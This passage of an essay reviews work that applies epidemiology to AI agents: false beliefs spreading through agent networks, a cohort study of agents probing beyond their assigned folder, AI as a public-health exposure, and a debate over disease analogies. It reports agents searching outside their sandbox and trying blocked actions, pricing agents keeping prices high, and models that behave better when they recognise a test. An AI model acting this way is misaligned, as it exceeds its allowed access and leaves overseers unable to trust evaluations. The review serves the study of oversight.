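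The researchers then connected 30 agents in a network. The claim reached 67% of the agents on average when their contacts mostly knew each other, and 43% when the connections were close to random. Cutting the long-distance links that help a virus reach new places might therefore do little to stop a false belief. Once all the agents had accepted the claim, they kept believing it even after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had established it, so removing the source at that stage would be too late. The agents gave one-word answers about weather and commuting times, so leading models doing real work may behave differently.

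### Model Medicine

When a developer asks why one agent adopts a harmful plan and another refuses, they are treating the agents more like patients than germs. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a medical discipline for AI models, with 15 branches. It compares the study of a network's internal structure to anatomy, and benchmarks to diagnostic tests. Changing a prompt counts as a non-invasive treatment, while full retraining resembles chemotherapy because it affects the whole model at once.

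Jihoon Jeong, a physician by training, rejects the charge that comparing AI faults to diseases treats models as people. He says the similarity is that doctors and AI engineers both have to understand and maintain a complicated system whose inner states they cannot observe directly, and doctors have had centuries to work out how. This is a reasonable defence of borrowing procedures such as standard case reports. But economies and jet engines are also complicated systems whose inner states are hard to observe, so the argument does not establish that AI faults fall into categories resembling diseases. Jeong also weakens his defence by giving models nicknames such as "The Neurotic Poet".

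The most substantial evidence comes from an economic simulation with 720 agents based on four models. Jeong compares a model's weights to DNA and its hardware, instructions and surroundings to a series of shells. Agents based on one model, Mistral, survived in 95% of cases when instructed to act as citizens and 15% when instructed to act as merchants. Claude Haiku's results barely changed with its assigned character. The effect of the instructions therefore depended heavily on the model. Epidemiologists look for this kind of interaction, but it can be described without the comparison to DNA.

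Much of the discipline does not exist yet. Jeong has built a tool that scans a model's internal activity, but three of the five layers in his diagnostic scheme are only concepts, and he describes the treatment framework as entirely theoretical.

### Following 200 agents at work

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) borrow a research method, the cohort study, rather than a list of diseases. In a cohort study, researchers follow a defined group over time, recording what its members do and what happens to them. The Nurses' Health Study followed more than 100,000 American nurses and helped show how smoking affects health. Jiang and Colditz treat each agent as a member of the cohort and its underlying model as its genes, which it may share with many other agents.

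In one experiment, 200 agents based on nine models each did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, for a total of 3,600 runs. Each agent learned which files it needed and that the others in its folder were not part of the task. Opening an unneeded file in the folder counted as "curiosity", which occurred in 23% of runs. "Probing" meant going beyond the folder, for example by searching the rest of the computer, trying something the system blocked or using private information. Agents probed in 18% of runs, and 72 of the 200 did so at least once. Merely listing the contents of another folder counted as probing, so the 18% is not a rate of harm.

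Agents that had been curious earlier in a task were more likely to probe later, with an odds ratio of 1.96. The odds of probing are the chance that an agent probes divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying these odds by 1.96 would raise a 2% chance of probing to about 3.8%, or a 20% chance to about 33%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.08 to 3.55, so the true association could be very weak or quite strong.

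The researchers adjusted for three things that might produce such a link even if curiosity had no effect:

- The model, because some models may be more inclined both to open extra files and to search the computer.
- The task, because a confusing one may encourage both.
- The number of commands the agent had already given, because an agent that has worked for longer has had more time to open an extra file and may also be more likely to probe.

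The study counted only curiosity that came before the probing, but it doesn't show that curiosity causes probing. Two agents with the same model and task can take different paths, and one that has misunderstood its instructions or run into an error may look everywhere for help, first in its own folder and then outside it. In that case, hiding the extra files would remove the curiosity and leave the probing. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent about 25% of probing, with an interval of 5% to 38%, but only if the link is causal. A developer has reason to be cautious about relying on that figure, because curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the last twelve while probing stayed at about the same level.

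Doctors use cohort studies partly because they cannot make people smoke, but researchers can experiment on AI agents. They could randomly leave the extra files out of half the folders, or copy an agent just before it opens an extra file and compare what happens with and without that file, much as Anthropic and AISI reran their incidents. Jiang and Colditz argue that telling an agent to be curious would measure its obedience instead of its curiosity, but these experiments don't require telling it anything. They would also be easy to run and would give better evidence about causes than a larger cohort.

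Cohorts are more useful for learning what agents do in ordinary work, where nobody controls the conditions. They also include the uneventful cases that incident records leave out. This cohort worked in an artificial environment, so its rates don't describe agents in real offices, but researchers could use the same method there.

In a separate study, Jiang and Colditz followed 106 agents through 20 tasks each and checked their answers. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Agents gave a wrong or missing answer in 30% of tasks overall, and if each had an independent 30% chance of failing every time, about 42% of pairs would have disagreed (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Knowing the model and the task therefore helps to predict the result but is not enough to predict it reliably.

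### AI as something people are exposed to

The remaining role for AI concerns the health of people rather than the health of agents. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI much as researchers study air pollution. Ambient exposure comes from AI in a person's surroundings, such as software that ranks the news or decides who sees a doctor first. Personal exposure comes from AI that people choose to use, such as a chatbot they ask about a symptom. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by an algorithm.

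Parikh and colleagues illustrate personal exposure with a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Of adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of college graduates. About 17% of all respondents used it for health, compared with 30% of Black adults, though some of the groups in the survey were small. These figures don't measure how AI affects the people who use it, and Parikh and colleagues say that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use with health.

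Ambient exposure is harder to study because almost everyone may have some. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would miss its effects, as in Rose's smoking example. Researchers could instead compare people before and after a company changes its safety filters, or compare countries with different rules. A single update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. If a company gave the update to some users earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to their health, researchers could compare the two groups much as John Snow compared the customers of two water companies.

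Parikh and colleagues point out that, unlike air pollution, which is bad for everyone, AI can help some people and harm others, or help in moderation and harm in excess. A chatbot also adapts to its user, so two people who each use it for an hour a day do not receive the same dose. Measuring hours of use would not have distinguished the two GPT-4 products in the Turkish experiment either. Teenagers who are already depressed may turn to chatbots for company, which could make the chatbots look like the cause of their depression.

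This approach suits the environment view because it focuses on the institutions that decide where AI is used. But the dose still depends on how the model behaves, so a researcher who recorded hours of use but not the model version could mistake a fault in one version for an effect of AI in general.

### Designed, copied and aware of tests

A company chooses how to train an AI model and can retrain it differently, whereas nobody designed the cholera bacillus. Investigators can therefore test explanations that a doctor could only infer, as Anthropic did when it retrained Mythos 5 from a midpoint. The company can also be held responsible for the model. But companies don't fully control what training produces, and they often discover a model's dispositions only by testing it.

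Copies of a model are more alike than any two patients, though the 19% of mismatched pairs shows that they do not always act alike. An epidemic usually slows down partly because some people are immune, but agents that share a model may nearly all be susceptible to the same message. Resetting an agent leaves it just as susceptible as before. However, a developer can update all the copies it hosts within hours, much faster than doctors could vaccinate a whole population, although a bad update would spread just as quickly.

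A doctor can usually aim to return a patient to health, and the body does much of the healing. A model has no earlier healthy state to return to, because it was not well-behaved before its safety training. Calling a model "healthy" can mean only that it does what somebody wants, and people want different things. The pricing agents that kept prices high were healthy by the sellers' standards but not by the customers'. A model that pursued a terrible goal flawlessly would have nothing wrong with it in the medical sense.

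Medicine has its own disputes about where illness begins, such as how high blood pressure must be before it needs treatment. AI researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by naming the outcome they want to prevent, as Jiang and Colditz did with probing, instead of defining a healthy agent.

Medical tests also depend on a disease behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing for it, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Patients do this too, for example by eating well before a check-up, and doctors respond by measuring things that patients cannot easily control. Developers do not yet have an equally dependable measure of a model's disposition.

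### Whether to use such comparisons at all

David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences outweigh the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences and have been studied intensively. AI could do harm through computers, courts, politics or the economy, few of which were built to resist it. Countries spend heavily on health, ban biological weapons and require doctors to report certain diseases. When Manheim wrote, AI had almost nothing comparable, and it was unclear who should report an incident or to whom. California now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, which weakens that last point, but the rules are far narrower than those for disease.

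Commenters answered that Manheim had made biology look too orderly. Pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and an immunologist often cannot predict whether a new vaccine will cause a dangerous reaction. Manheim replied that immunologists have accepted, if expensive, ways to find out, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. This difference is real, and the 2026 cyber-testing incidents support it because the testing itself put outsiders at risk.

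Another commenter argued that it is meaningless to ask whether AI and disease are similar overall, because a comparison is good or bad only for a particular point. Two people may look very similar to a heart surgeon but have nothing in common when they choose a film. Manheim accepted that careful comparisons can help, and he didn't mind people citing COVID-19 as a reason to act early against something that grows exponentially. His objection was to sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens, because people who hear them rarely ask which similarities matter. The commenter is right about the logic, and Manheim is probably right about how people use such comparisons in public debate.

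A broader objection to analogies for AI is that speakers can choose whichever one creates the impression they want, and listeners may come away thinking they have learned how AI works. Comparing AI to smallpox suggests that we should eradicate it, and comparing it to gut bacteria suggests that we could hardly live without it, but neither comparison is evidence about any actual system. On this view, people should argue directly from what is known about AI.

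People usually defend analogies with disease by pointing out that nobody can observe future AI systems, so any forecast has to start from something familiar. Extending current trends also assumes that the future will resemble a chosen part of the past, though perhaps less openly. This is a good reason to use analogies to find ideas, but not to treat them as evidence. One way to check an argument based on disease is to restate it without mentioning disease. For example, the claim that a harmful plan will die out if each agent passes it to fewer than one other on average still makes sense, and researchers can test it. They can't test the claim that danger lies in the "shape" of an AI's reasoning until someone defines "shape".
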